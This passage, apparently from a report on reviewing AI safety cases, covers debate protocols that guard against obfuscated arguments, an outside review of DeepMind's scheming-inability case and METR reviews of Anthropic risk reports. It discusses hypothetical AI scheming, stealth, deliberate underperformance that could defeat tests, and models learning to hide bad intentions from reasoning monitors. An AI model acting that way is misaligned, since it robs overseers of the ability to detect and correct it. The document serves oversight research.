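4. These new probabilities imply a probability for the original claim. If it differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover bet on, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
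5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 on it for higher stakes.
6. When the claims are simple enough, a human judges the last one, and the players settle the final bet against that verdict.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. If it misstates a probability, it must either contradict itself in a later round or be judged by the human at the end.

Suppose, for example, that Larch is safe only if all three of its subclaims hold, that a human can judge each subclaim directly, and that the prover's answer is that Larch is safe. The stakes are 1/9 for the opening reward, 1/3 for the bet after the split and 1 for the bet on the human's verdict.

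| Situation | Estimator's probabilities | Prover's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| All three subclaims are true, and the estimator is honest. | 100% for Larch's safety and for each subclaim | 1/9 |
| All three are true, but the estimator pretends that one is false. | 0% for Larch's safety, 67% for each subclaim | 1/3 |
| One is false, and neither player knows which. | 0% for Larch's safety, 67% for each subclaim | 0 |

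In the second situation, the prover bets that 67% is too low for one of the subclaims. The human finds the subclaim true, and the prover gains 1 − 0.67 = 0.33, so the estimator would have done better to be honest. In the third, the prover can make the same bet, but it wins 0.33 two thirds of the time and loses 0.67 one third of the time, for an average of zero. The estimator therefore does well by reporting its uncertainty, whereas in ordinary debate the critic would have had to guess which subclaim was false.

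### Stability and the two theorems

The game works only if small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the main claim, a condition the paper calls stability. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly, a breakdown is ρ-stable when the chance of a wrong answer to the main claim is at most ρ × ε, however the errors coincide. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

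| How the subclaims support the main claim | ρ |
|---|---|
| Any two of three are enough, and all three are true. | 1.5 |
| All three must hold. | 3 |
| A majority of studies must find that a drug works, and two thirds do. | 4 |
| A majority of 99 studies must find that it works, and exactly 50 do. | 50 |
| All 400 must hold. | 400 |

The paper's own example is the drug studies. To overturn a two-thirds majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favorable ones. Each favorable study would need a 25% chance of error before the conclusion could be certain to flip, and the ratio of those two probabilities is 1 / 0.25 = 4.

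The paper's main theorem has two parts. In both, d is the number of times the players split a claim, and the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round.

- **Completeness.** If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its breakdown is ρ-stable, it can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average by being honest, however capable the estimator is.
- **Soundness.** For any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η. P is the share of questions the prover answers correctly, and η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computing power.

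In the Larch example, ρ is 3 and d is 1, so the promised reward is 1/9, as in the table. A developer without an answer key could compare the prover's average reward with this figure to tell whether training had worked. This check would be very useful for safety cases, but it works only if the estimator plays close to its best.

The soundness result holds only on average over many questions, so the prover could still win with a particular unsound safety case. The proof also uses the true answers to construct the estimator. Nobody would have those answers in practice, so training would have to find a good estimator some other way. The computing power in the proof grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the prover has to split claims into only a few parts at a time.

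### Why the game rejects some true claims

Now suppose that all 400 subclaims in the larger safety case are true and the prover knows it, but the stakes are still those for ρ = 3. The estimator predicts that exactly one subclaim is false, so by its estimate the top claim is certainly false, and it gives each subclaim a 99.75% chance of being true. The prover can challenge any subclaim and win, but it gains only 0.0025, when an honest prover should earn 0.11. A false argument would have earned 0, and the difference between 0 and 0.0025 would be very hard to notice in training.

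Raising the stakes to suit ρ = 400 would not solve the problem, because the promised reward would fall to 1/400², or 1/160,000. The true claim therefore counts as unproven in the game. The prover can still win if it finds any other breakdown that is stable, and training would encourage it to look for one.

Prover-estimator debate protects the judge from obfuscated arguments, but it rejects unstable arguments whether or not they are sound. It therefore doesn't solve the problem Barnes and Christiano posed, which was to tell long sound arguments from long unsound ones.

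### Results from 2026

The first end-to-end test with language models, by Guan and Hou (described earlier), was discouraging because the models did not learn to play usefully.

In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposed a simpler game. The advocate splits its claim into subclaims and states which are true. If the critic shows that this breakdown is too sensitive to errors, the advocate loses at once. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how the subclaims combine, and the game continues on that subclaim until a human judges the last claim.

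For example, suppose the advocate says that two thirds of the papers in a field support a modeling assumption. If it is lying and no majority supports the assumption, at least a quarter of the papers it counts as supportive are not, so the critic has at least a 25% chance of catching the lie by checking one of them at random. If the advocate says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single miscounted paper would erase the majority, and the critic can object to the narrow margin instead of reading all 50.

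The critic needs to know only how the subclaims combine, not where the flaw is. If the top claim is false, the critic has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of exposing the advocate in each run, and it can repeat the game. This result holds for every question, while the earlier one holds only on average.

The number of levels matters as well as the number of subclaims. Suppose a safety case splits each claim into three subclaims over six levels, giving 729 claims at the bottom. If all three subclaims must hold at every level, ρ^d is 3⁶, or 729, so random checks are no better than reading everything. If any two of the three are enough and the advocate says all three are true, ρ^d is 1.5⁶, or about 11. A critic then needs only 33 runs for a 95% chance of exposing a false top claim.

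Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions. A checker that is right with probability 1 − ε, whether the claim is true or false, needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d answers. With 400 essential subclaims and a 5% error rate, that is 360 answers. The theorem concerns the worst case, in which the flaw is where the reviewer seldom looks, so experienced reviewers can do better on ordinary safety cases.

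*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) does without the second debater but similarly requires the result to survive a small share of wrong human answers. It suggests achieving this by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This would not help with mistakes that most people make.

### A safety case that depends on a solution

The stakes are clearest in the 2025 sketch by Buhl and colleagues of a safety case for an AI research agent that learned honesty through debate. The agent works in an offline data center, and its top claim is that it won't cause unacceptable harm, for example by sabotaging research. This depends on four claims:

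1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives correct answers nearly all the time.
3. Its error rate stays low during use, because training continues.
4. The few remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues consider obfuscated arguments the main threat to the second claim, because a well-trained agent could use them to win debates. They rely on prover-estimator debate to remove this threat, so they need to show that questions in AI research have stable answers. They did not know how to support this and left the space for the evidence blank. When a question has no stable answer, the agent's answer goes unused, which is safe but would make the agent of little use if it happened often.

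They also describe a related trick that prover-estimator debate would miss. An author could define the same term differently in different subclaims, so that each is true by itself but they can't validly be combined. In Larch's case, "attack" might mean a single message in one subclaim and a whole conversation in another. A human who judges only one small claim at the end would not notice the change in meaning.

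When Buhl and colleagues wrote the sketch, the protocol was still unpublished. An early version of the protocol paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and corrected the error, which the July 2026 version explains. A developer who had cited the early version in a real safety case would have submitted an unsound case in good faith.

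Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques. They suggest combining it with independent arguments, such as tests of the agent's behavior, so that the safety case could still hold if any one of them were flawed.

### Rules for reviewing long safety cases

These results suggest three rules for reviewers, though nobody has tested them on safety cases.

One safeguard is to limit the number of essential subclaims, meaning those whose failure would by itself defeat the top claim. If reviewers can closely check 20 subclaims, the case should have no more than 20 essential ones. Background material can be any length. Reviewers should also limit depth, because sensitivities multiply from one level to the next. If each claim splits into three parts that must all hold, three levels of splitting give 27 essential claims at the bottom level.

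Second, reviewers can ask for enough margin that slightly lower confidence in the subclaims would not change the conclusion. Adding up the doubts about the essential subclaims gives an upper bound on the doubt about the top claim, even if the subclaims are not independent. Three essential subclaims with 2% doubt each leave at most 6% doubt, or 9% if the author was slightly overconfident and the true figure is 3% each. For 400 essential subclaims with 0.5% doubt each, the sum is 200%, so these figures offer no assurance.

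Backup safeguards improve the margin. If any two of three safeguards are enough and each has a 2% chance of failing, the system has at most a 3% chance of being unprotected, and only about 0.1% if they fail independently. But the backups must exist in the system, and an author cannot create them by rewording the argument.

The third rule is to reject a case if the author offers no stable breakdown, even if nobody has found a flaw. This fits the principle that a system is presumed unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. The rule also lets an AI critic object that the top claim fails if any one of 400 subclaims is false. This is a better objection than "there is an error somewhere" because reviewers can check it from the structure of the argument.

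The rules would exclude some sound cases. Consider the regulator whose reviewers accepted 98% of sound cases and 80% of unsound ones after the developers tuned their cases. Suppose the third rule excludes 40% of the sound cases they would have accepted and 80% of the unsound ones. The likelihood ratio of acceptance rises from 1.2 to 3.7, but 27 out of 70 sound cases no longer pass. The real percentages are unknown, and if the rule excluded both kinds equally often, it would cause delay without adding assurance.

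Some of the excluded cases could be important, since Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough. Experts often have good reasons for confidence that they cannot write down as steps a layperson could check. Mathematical proofs are also unstable, since one wrong step can ruin them, but authors can verify the mathematical parts of an argument with a proof checker such as Lean. For other claims, the developer may have to run more tests, add a safeguard or narrow the scope, all of which take time and money.

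Authors can also game a limit on length. They can merge 400 precise subclaims into 20 vague ones, such as "the filter is adequately tested," without removing any of the ways the case could fail. Reviewers should choose a few broad subclaims at random and ask the author to break them down on the spot. If one of them depends on dozens of separate facts that must all be true, the case is longer than it looks.

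## Reviewing the substance of a case: an outside review of a DeepMind safety case

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers later spent about four person-months looking for reasons to reject the case. They redid much of the analysis themselves, so good prose alone could not have satisfied them. Stephen Barrett and colleagues describe the review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026.

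DeepMind's argument has two branches:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and its ability to use that knowledge. DeepMind supported the first branch of its safety case with published research and its own analysis of threats. It supported the second with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

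The conclusion follows if both branches hold. The second branch has a backup, because the model only has to lack one of the two abilities, but a model that deliberately underperformed could invalidate both sets of tests at once. The first branch has no backup, so if a model can cause severe harm without either ability, the test results don't support the conclusion.

### The order of work

Each reviewer worked about one day a week for three months. The team knew system safety, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though for some members this was a first safety case. After studying the method, they worked roughly in this order:

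1. Each member read the case alone and wrote down doubts before any discussion.
2. They asked what decision the case supported, what harm it covered and where the model would run.
3. They drew their own model of the deployed system.
4. They worked out their own risk pathways, the routes by which the system could cause severe harm.
5. Two members took one branch each, looked for defeaters at every step, and then criticized each other's lists.
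6. They judged how strongly the evidence supported each claim.
7. They built three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

In the second step, the reviewers found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they had to adopt a definition: more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. DeepMind had also limited the case to "internal deployment" without saying whether this meant its own staff or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

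The reviewers' model of the system had eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve changes. DeepMind's tests mainly covered one of them, the language model itself. The other components can supply abilities that the model lacks. The model can learn about its surroundings from memory and instructions, and a series of harmless-looking actions can add up to something no monitor flags.

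### An analogy in place of evidence

DeepMind's claim about stealth depends on the premise that humans "subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". If ordinary supervision stops all but the most skilled human saboteurs, a model under similar supervision would need similar skill. DeepMind labels the evidence for this premise "threat modelling and examples" in its diagram.

Barrett and colleagues looked for the threat models and the examples but found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees had historically been good enough. They describe this as an intuitive analogy. It assumes that companies will supervise AI agents at least as closely as they supervise people. DeepMind concedes in its list of defeaters that companies may not, especially if models produce more code than people can review. A reviewer who checked only that every claim in the diagram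 had evidence beneath it would have passed this claim.

The reviewers then looked for cases where people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, the people involved had access to a sensitive system and the usual checks failed, so the harm required no stealth.

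Knight Capital is the weaker example, because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, but CrowdStrike alone is enough to refute the premise as DeepMind worded it. DeepMind could reply that both incidents were accidents, while its argument concerns deliberate sabotage. A misaligned model could still make a similar change on purpose and pass it off as a mistake, which would take some concealment but perhaps not the stealth of a top human.

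One of the reviewers' risk pathways applies the same point to Google, and it doesn't depend on the AI using stealth or having situational awareness. An engineer gives an AI coding agent broad access to live systems. The agent submits a change that passes the automated checks, and a colleague approves it without noticing that it makes an outage more likely. Under normal traffic, the change sets off a chain of failures in Google Cloud that affects payment processors, airlines and hospitals.

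DeepMind could exclude this pathway by limiting its top claim to scheming, as most of its paper does. The reviewers recommended either narrowing the claim in this way or broadening the argument. The top claim is currently that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", and the reviewers understood DeepMind to have chosen this broad wording deliberately.

### Eleven tests that amount to three

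The reviewers weighed the evidence by considering likelihood ratios for the test results instead of for acceptance. They did not publish numbers, because the estimates were too subjective and the tests overlapped.

Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness required the model to notice that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. If a model without situational awareness is twice as likely to fail each distinct test as a model with it, eleven independent failures would multiply the odds that the model lacks situational awareness by 2¹¹, or 2,048, while three would multiply them by 8.

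The reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini did not reliably do what these tests measured, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in actual use. They thought two of the five stealth tests were informative. The two members who weighed the evidence found that doing so helped their own understanding, but said the results were "not directly useful".

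The first counter-case includes an objection that applies to any frontier model. Safety engineers often have to show that a dangerous failure has a probability of around one in a billion. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion tests without a failure. No developer could meet that standard with tests of a model's behavior. The other two counter-cases concern DeepMind's reliance on human oversight and the lack of evidence about the company's own processes, such as how it controls changes to a model after testing.

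### Praise, missing material and DeepMind's part

Barrett and colleagues praised the case for its clear structure, thoughtful tests and openness about some of its own defeaters. They commended DeepMind for releasing the tests publicly and attributed the gaps in the case to the state of the field.

The reviewers worked from little besides published documents. They had no description of the deployed system, no log of hazards, and no details of who would use the model or supervise it. DeepMind may have had such records. It explained what it meant by the top claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but the published review doesn't include a reply from DeepMind.

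The reviewers also judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, without knowing whether DeepMind had used it to make one. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), lists deceptive alignment among the dangerous capabilities Google tested for, but that does not show what role this safety case played. If the case was only a research paper, some of its omissions are easier to excuse.

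### Why rebuild the argument

A reviewer who reads a safety case from start to finish sees the risks the author chose to discuss, in the author's words. Each step may look reasonable, and nothing in the text shows that a risk is missing. If the reviewer first lists the ways the system could cause harm, they can check the case against a list that better writing cannot change.

Larch's third subclaim, for example, is that nobody *outside* the company can run a copy without the filter. A reviewer who began by listing possible poisoners might include an employee, whom none of the three subclaims covers. Someone checking the evidence for each subclaim could easily miss that omission.

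Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers form their own view of the risks before reading the developer's. They could not fully follow this advice because they read the case before drawing up their pathways. Their review also had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the rebuilding added. Many of the findings were already among the doubts that members wrote down after the first reading, at least when the team pooled them. Members with more experience of AI and safety assurance found more. Because the team set out to find faults, only a trial on cases already known to be flawed or sound could show how well the method distinguishes them.

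One round of review took four person-months, and there was no revised case to read afterward. At that rate, a regulator receiving one case a week would need about 17 full-time reviewers to review each case once. DeepMind limited its case to the model's immediate successors within four months, so a three-month review would have used up most of that period even if it had started on the day of publication.

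The reviewers say that in a closer exchange with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. A regulator could do this routinely by having several experienced people read each new case separately for a day, pool their doubts, and return any case that lacks a definition of harm, a description of the system or an analysis of hazards. This would save months on incomplete cases. It would save less time with an AI author, which can produce all three documents overnight, so the regulator would still need people to rebuild the argument for cases that pass this check. Those people could reuse their own risk pathways for later versions of the same system, as long as the author never sees the pathways.

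### Reviewers with more access

METR, a research organization that measures the abilities of AI models, has reviewed several risk reports by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Each report argues from evidence that a risk is low, though Anthropic does not call them safety cases. METR had much more access than DeepMind's reviewers did, and it found errors that nobody could have found by reading the text alone.

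For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted report and answered questions about its assumptions. One question was about the reasoning Claude writes out before it answers. If training penalizes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to hide them, which makes monitoring its reasoning less useful. Anthropic first answered that this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR also interviewed an employee who had not seen the company's answers, and METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not check every answer, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer model.

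A later dispute concerned a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic relied mainly on it to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 could not soon replace an entry-level researcher, and reported that none of the 16 thought it could. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that three of them had first said replacement was likely within three months and two had said it was already possible, and that Anthropic had followed up with these five. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five never directly changed their answer. The lowest probability the survey offered was "<50% chance", so all 16 could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%.

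METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because there had been no credible reports of the model automating dangerous research in months of public use. But it judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this, so Anthropic's argument was unsound even though its conclusion was probably right. METR can report both findings because it rates each claim separately for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and its own agreement, which a simple accept or reject would not allow.

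Anthropic changed its reports in response. Between drafts of the 2025 review, METR's count fell from 6 significant and 17 minor issues to 3 significant and 9 minor. After Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR dropped 2 significant and 6 minor issues. But such counts are a poor measure of added assurance. Two of the six minor issues were that Anthropic had not explained the reasoning behind a statement, and a company can fix that by either explaining the statement or deleting it. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions and recommends its review of the original, which lets readers see what Anthropic argued before it knew the objections.

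As a condition of METR's access, Anthropic could veto publication of the 2026 reviews of Opus 4.6, although it did not. It held the same right in October 2026, when *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reviewed a newer report using only the company's internal version. A veto right can make a reviewer cautious even if the company never uses it.

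In November, METR published work based on far more private data. Anthropic could redact information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of METR's judgment on trust. METR was still free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk was low in July but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

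METR has also assessed risks without starting from a developer's argument. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A developer cannot persuade this kind of reviewer by writing a better case, though it still controls much of the information the reviewer sees.

### Safety cases that begin too late

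Even a thorough review may come too late to affect how a developer builds its model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes this criticism of frontier AI safety cases. In established practice, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. They identify hazards, change the design to reduce them, and record why the remaining risk is acceptable. Frontier AI developers mostly wait until a model is finished, then argue that tests have not found it dangerous. The paper contrasts this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, with testing as only one part of the safety argument.

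They add that AI researchers justify using safety cases by pointing to their record in other industries. If the researchers leave out the methods behind that record, the justification no longer applies, and the result may be "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision. They also criticize a published template that attaches evidence to a claim without explaining why the evidence supports it. Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind's case has the same fault and also lacks a hazard analysis.

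Developers make choices that affect a language model's hazards, even though they don't design it part by part like an engine and many of its abilities become apparent only after training. Feakins and colleagues give the example of changing a model's training to limit what it can do with chemical and biological weapons.

Reviewers can therefore ask for the history of the design as well as the argument. For Larch, this history might include a dated entry in which an engineer worried about attacks in other languages, followed by a change to the filter and a new test. Reviewers should compare this history with the change records that the company's software keeps automatically.

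## Testing reviewers with planted flaws

The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found many faults, but their review could not show how many they missed or whether they would have accepted a sound case. A regulator can measure both by planting a serious flaw in copies of safety cases it believes are sound, then sending the clean and flawed versions through its normal review. Medical journals have tested their reviewers with planted errors since at least the 1990s.

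### Running the test

1. Collect recent safety cases that experts have checked closely and believe sound.
2. Make a copy of each with one flaw that makes the case unsound. Make a harmless edit of similar length in the clean version, so that traces of editing don't give the flawed copy away.
3. Before anyone reviews the copy, write down the flaw, why it defeats the top claim, and what comment would count as finding it.
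4. Add both versions to the ordinary review queue without saying which cases are tests. No reviewer should see both versions of a case.
5. Score each verdict and, separately, the comments that come with it.
6. Withdraw the test cases before anyone acts on the verdicts.

Each copy should have only one flaw. A reviewer with a 30% chance of noticing any one flaw would have a 96% chance of noticing at least one of nine, so a copy with nine flaws would make a poor reviewer look excellent. Test cases should also be a small share of the queue. Reviewers who learn that half of what they read is flawed will become more suspicious, and the test will understate how many unsound cases they normally accept.

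Reviewers also need the supporting files they would get with a real case. In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), which tested audits of AI-produced research on a balanced set of examples, audits of the manuscript alone were 53.7% accurate, barely better than guessing. Audits that included records of the work were 81.5% accurate. If the planted flaw is in a test, the regulator therefore has to edit the test report as well as the safety case.

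### Choosing the flaws

A regulator can use published lists of defeaters to avoid planting only the flaws that first come to mind. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts the defeaters from six safety arguments into seven categories, including logical fallacies, problems in the operating environment and invalid evidence. One fallacy in the taxonomy is to assume that a drone can receive a signal in the air because it can receive one on the ground.

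Suppose the company behind Larch, the chemistry assistant, has repeated its filter test in twenty languages, and experts now consider the safety case sound. A regulator could make four flawed copies of it.

| Type of flaw | What the copy changes | How a reviewer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Missing hazard | It leaves out theft of the model's files, with the subclaim and evidence about it. | By listing the hazards independently |
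| Irrelevant evidence | The hired attackers asked for help with computer viruses instead of chemical weapons. | By reading the test report |
| Hidden assumption | The attackers wrote only in English, but the claim still covers every language. | By comparing the test report with the claim |
| Invalid step | Staff see only the accounts that the filter flags, so they cannot catch those that get past it. | By comparing two sections of the case |

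The regulator should grade each flaw by severity (how much harm could follow if reviewers accept the case) and by depth (how much work it takes to notice the flaw). The two are easy to confuse. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in scientific papers at three levels of severity, which they called subtle, clear and blatant. Their subtle errors included typos, which a reviewer might reasonably let pass. A test of safety reviewers should count a flaw toward the false acceptance rate only if it makes the case unsound, however hard it is to notice.

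Many of the planted flaws should be omissions, such as a hazard missing from a safety case. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI review systems. All eleven systems missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence.

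### Working out the result

Suppose reviewers read 60 clean cases and 60 flawed copies, and accept 54 of the clean cases and 15 of the flawed ones.

- Acceptance rate for sound cases: 54 / 60 = 90%
- False acceptance rate: 15 / 60 = 25%
- Likelihood ratio of acceptance: 0.90 / 0.25 = 3.6

An acceptance by these reviewers therefore multiplies the odds that a case is sound by 3.6. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 16% to 37% for the false acceptance rate and from about 2.3 to 5.6 for the multiplier.

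These intervals are valid only if the 60 flawed copies are independent. If they come from 15 safety cases with four flawed copies each, reviewers may do well on every copy of an easy case and badly on every copy of a hard one. With a correlation of 0.3 between results on copies of the same case, the 60 copies give about as much information as 32 independent ones (60 / (1 + 3 × 0.3)). The interval for the false acceptance rate then widens to about 13% to 42%. Zubeldia and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole papers instead of single errors when calculating their intervals.

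The regulator must plant many flawed copies to show that the false acceptance rate is low. Reviewers who accept 5% of unsound cases have a 0.95ⁿ chance of rejecting n flawed copies in a row, which is 5.1% for 58 copies and 4.8% for 59. The regulator needs 59 rejections in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. If the reviewers accept one flawed copy, the regulator needs 93 copies in all. At one copy a month, reaching 59 would take almost five years, and many of the reviewers may have left by then.

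The test would also take a lot of labor. If each review took four person-months, as the DeepMind review did, 120 reviews would take 40 person-years. To reduce the work, a regulator could test reviewers on single sections of a safety case or pool its results with other regulators'. Single sections make the test easier, though, because a reviewer who catches a flaw in ten pages may miss it in 500. An AI reviewer could read all 120 cases in a day or so, so a regulator would have little reason not to test one before using it.

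### Scoring the comments

A reviewer can reject a flawed copy for the wrong reason, or find the flaw and accept the copy anyway. Suppose the 60 verdicts on flawed copies break down as follows.

| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Comments identify the planted flaw | 36 | 6 |
| Comments do not identify it | 9 | 9 |

The reviewers found the flaw in 42 copies (70%) but accepted six of those copies, much as the AI reviewers in *BadScientist* (2025) often voiced concerns and then accepted the paper. To prevent those six acceptances, the reviewers need a rule about which flaws require rejection, not training in spotting flaws. The nine rejections for reasons other than the planted flaw deserve little credit, because the reviewers also rejected six of the 60 clean cases.

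Scorers need a strict standard for what counts as finding a flaw, since a remark like "testing may be incomplete" fits almost any safety case. The experts in *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* rated each part of a defeater 0 if it was absent, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. A regulator could score reviewers' comments on the same scale and count only the 2s. The experts often disagreed, so two people should score each comment without knowing the verdict.

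### Estimating the flaws that everyone missed

Planted flaws measure how reviewers handle flaws the regulator already knows about. The overlap between two reviewers' findings gives a rough idea of how many other flaws remain.

Suppose two reviewers read a new safety case separately. The first finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, and six are the same. The second reviewer has found half of the flaws the first found. If the second reviewer also found half of all the flaws, the total is 20, or 12 × 10 / 6. Together the two have found 16, so about four remain.

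Bloomfield used this fish-counting method to estimate that ChatGPT and Gemini had found 40 of about 70 defeaters to the claims in a project report. He estimated that they had found 20 of about 30 of the most important ones, which he called "fat fish". He described the figures as "not meaningful" but thought the approach might be useful.

It can be hard to decide whether two reviewers have found the same flaw. Gemini's objection was that a particular model of the system left out timing and hardware failures, while ChatGPT's was more general, that too much abstraction could conceal defects. Bloomfield classed Gemini's objection as a specific instance of ChatGPT's. In the example with two reviewers, treating the findings in two such pairs as separate flaws would cut the overlap from six to four and raise the estimated total from 20 to 30.

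Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If the safety case has ten more flaws that neither reviewer can see, the true total is 30, but the overlap is the same and the estimate is still 20.

Litvak's results suggest how strong this effect can be. Each of the eleven systems missed between 29 and 70 of the 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, the chance of all eleven missing a particular error would have been about 1 in 6,500, but all eleven missed the same seven errors.

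The estimate can also be too high. Reviewers who look for different things will flag few of the same flaws, even if together they have found nearly all of them. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that human reviewers and AI systems mostly flagged different paragraphs of the same papers. Pairing a person with an AI reviewer may therefore help find flaws but give a poor estimate of how many there are. A high estimate is still a reason to keep looking, but a low one from two similar reviewers is weak evidence that few flaws remain.

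### What medical journals found

For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues sent a fictitious drug trial with ten major planted errors to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. Of the 203 who reviewed it, 15 recommended accepting it and 117 recommended rejecting it. Those who recommended acceptance had found 17% of the major errors, compared with 39% for those who recommended rejection. About two thirds of the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

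In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Fiona Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who responded commented on an average of two of the eight. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference to how many weaknesses they found.

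The largest of these trials had similar results. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) studied 607 reviewers at the medical journal *BMJ*. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major planted errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often found biased randomization, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had found this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

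Training helped only slightly. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of the evidence up to April 2022, reports that, on average, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. These figures come from one study of 418 reviewers, and Cochrane rates the evidence as low-certainty.

Journal reviewers are usually volunteers who spend a few hours on a paper, so safety reviewers who work for weeks should do better. The trials also had no matched clean papers, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio from them. But reviewers found 29% of the errors in papers that had nine each. If each paper had contained just one of those errors, most reviewers would have missed the only reason to reject it.

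### How well AI reviewers do

Tests of AI reviewers on assurance cases have mostly lacked known answers. Yu and colleagues could not calculate detection rates for their four models because companies keep expert reviews of real cases confidential. Instead, one of the researchers rated how informative, coherent and useful the AI reviews were. When the models had step-by-step instructions, most reviews scored near the top for informativeness, but an informative review can still miss a fatal flaw.

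Two of the four assurance cases also contained genuine notation faults, such as duplicate labels, and the models sometimes failed to list all the duplicates. A regulator should not plant faults of this kind, because a simple program can find them.

An older experiment, *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024), did have an answer key, the defeaters that human analysts had written. It gave GPT-3.5 claims from two assurance cases, one for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system and one for a drone's battery. The model completely missed fewer than 15% of the analysts' defeaters and suggested some they had overlooked, including birds attacking the drone.

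GPT-3.5 tended to miss defeaters that questioned an unstated assumption, such as that a 10 MHz signal in the collider was the right one to monitor. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but this weakness is worth testing for in newer models. The experiment presented one claim at a time, so it could not test whether the model would detect a missing hazard or an invalid step between claims.

Better record-keeping could supply more answer keys. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording who raised each defeater and how, which version and component it affects, why it matters and whether anyone has resolved it. The researchers demonstrated the form on two systems but have not yet tested it with users. A regulator could fill in the same form for each planted flaw, and completed forms from real reviews would be a good source of realistic flaws to plant.

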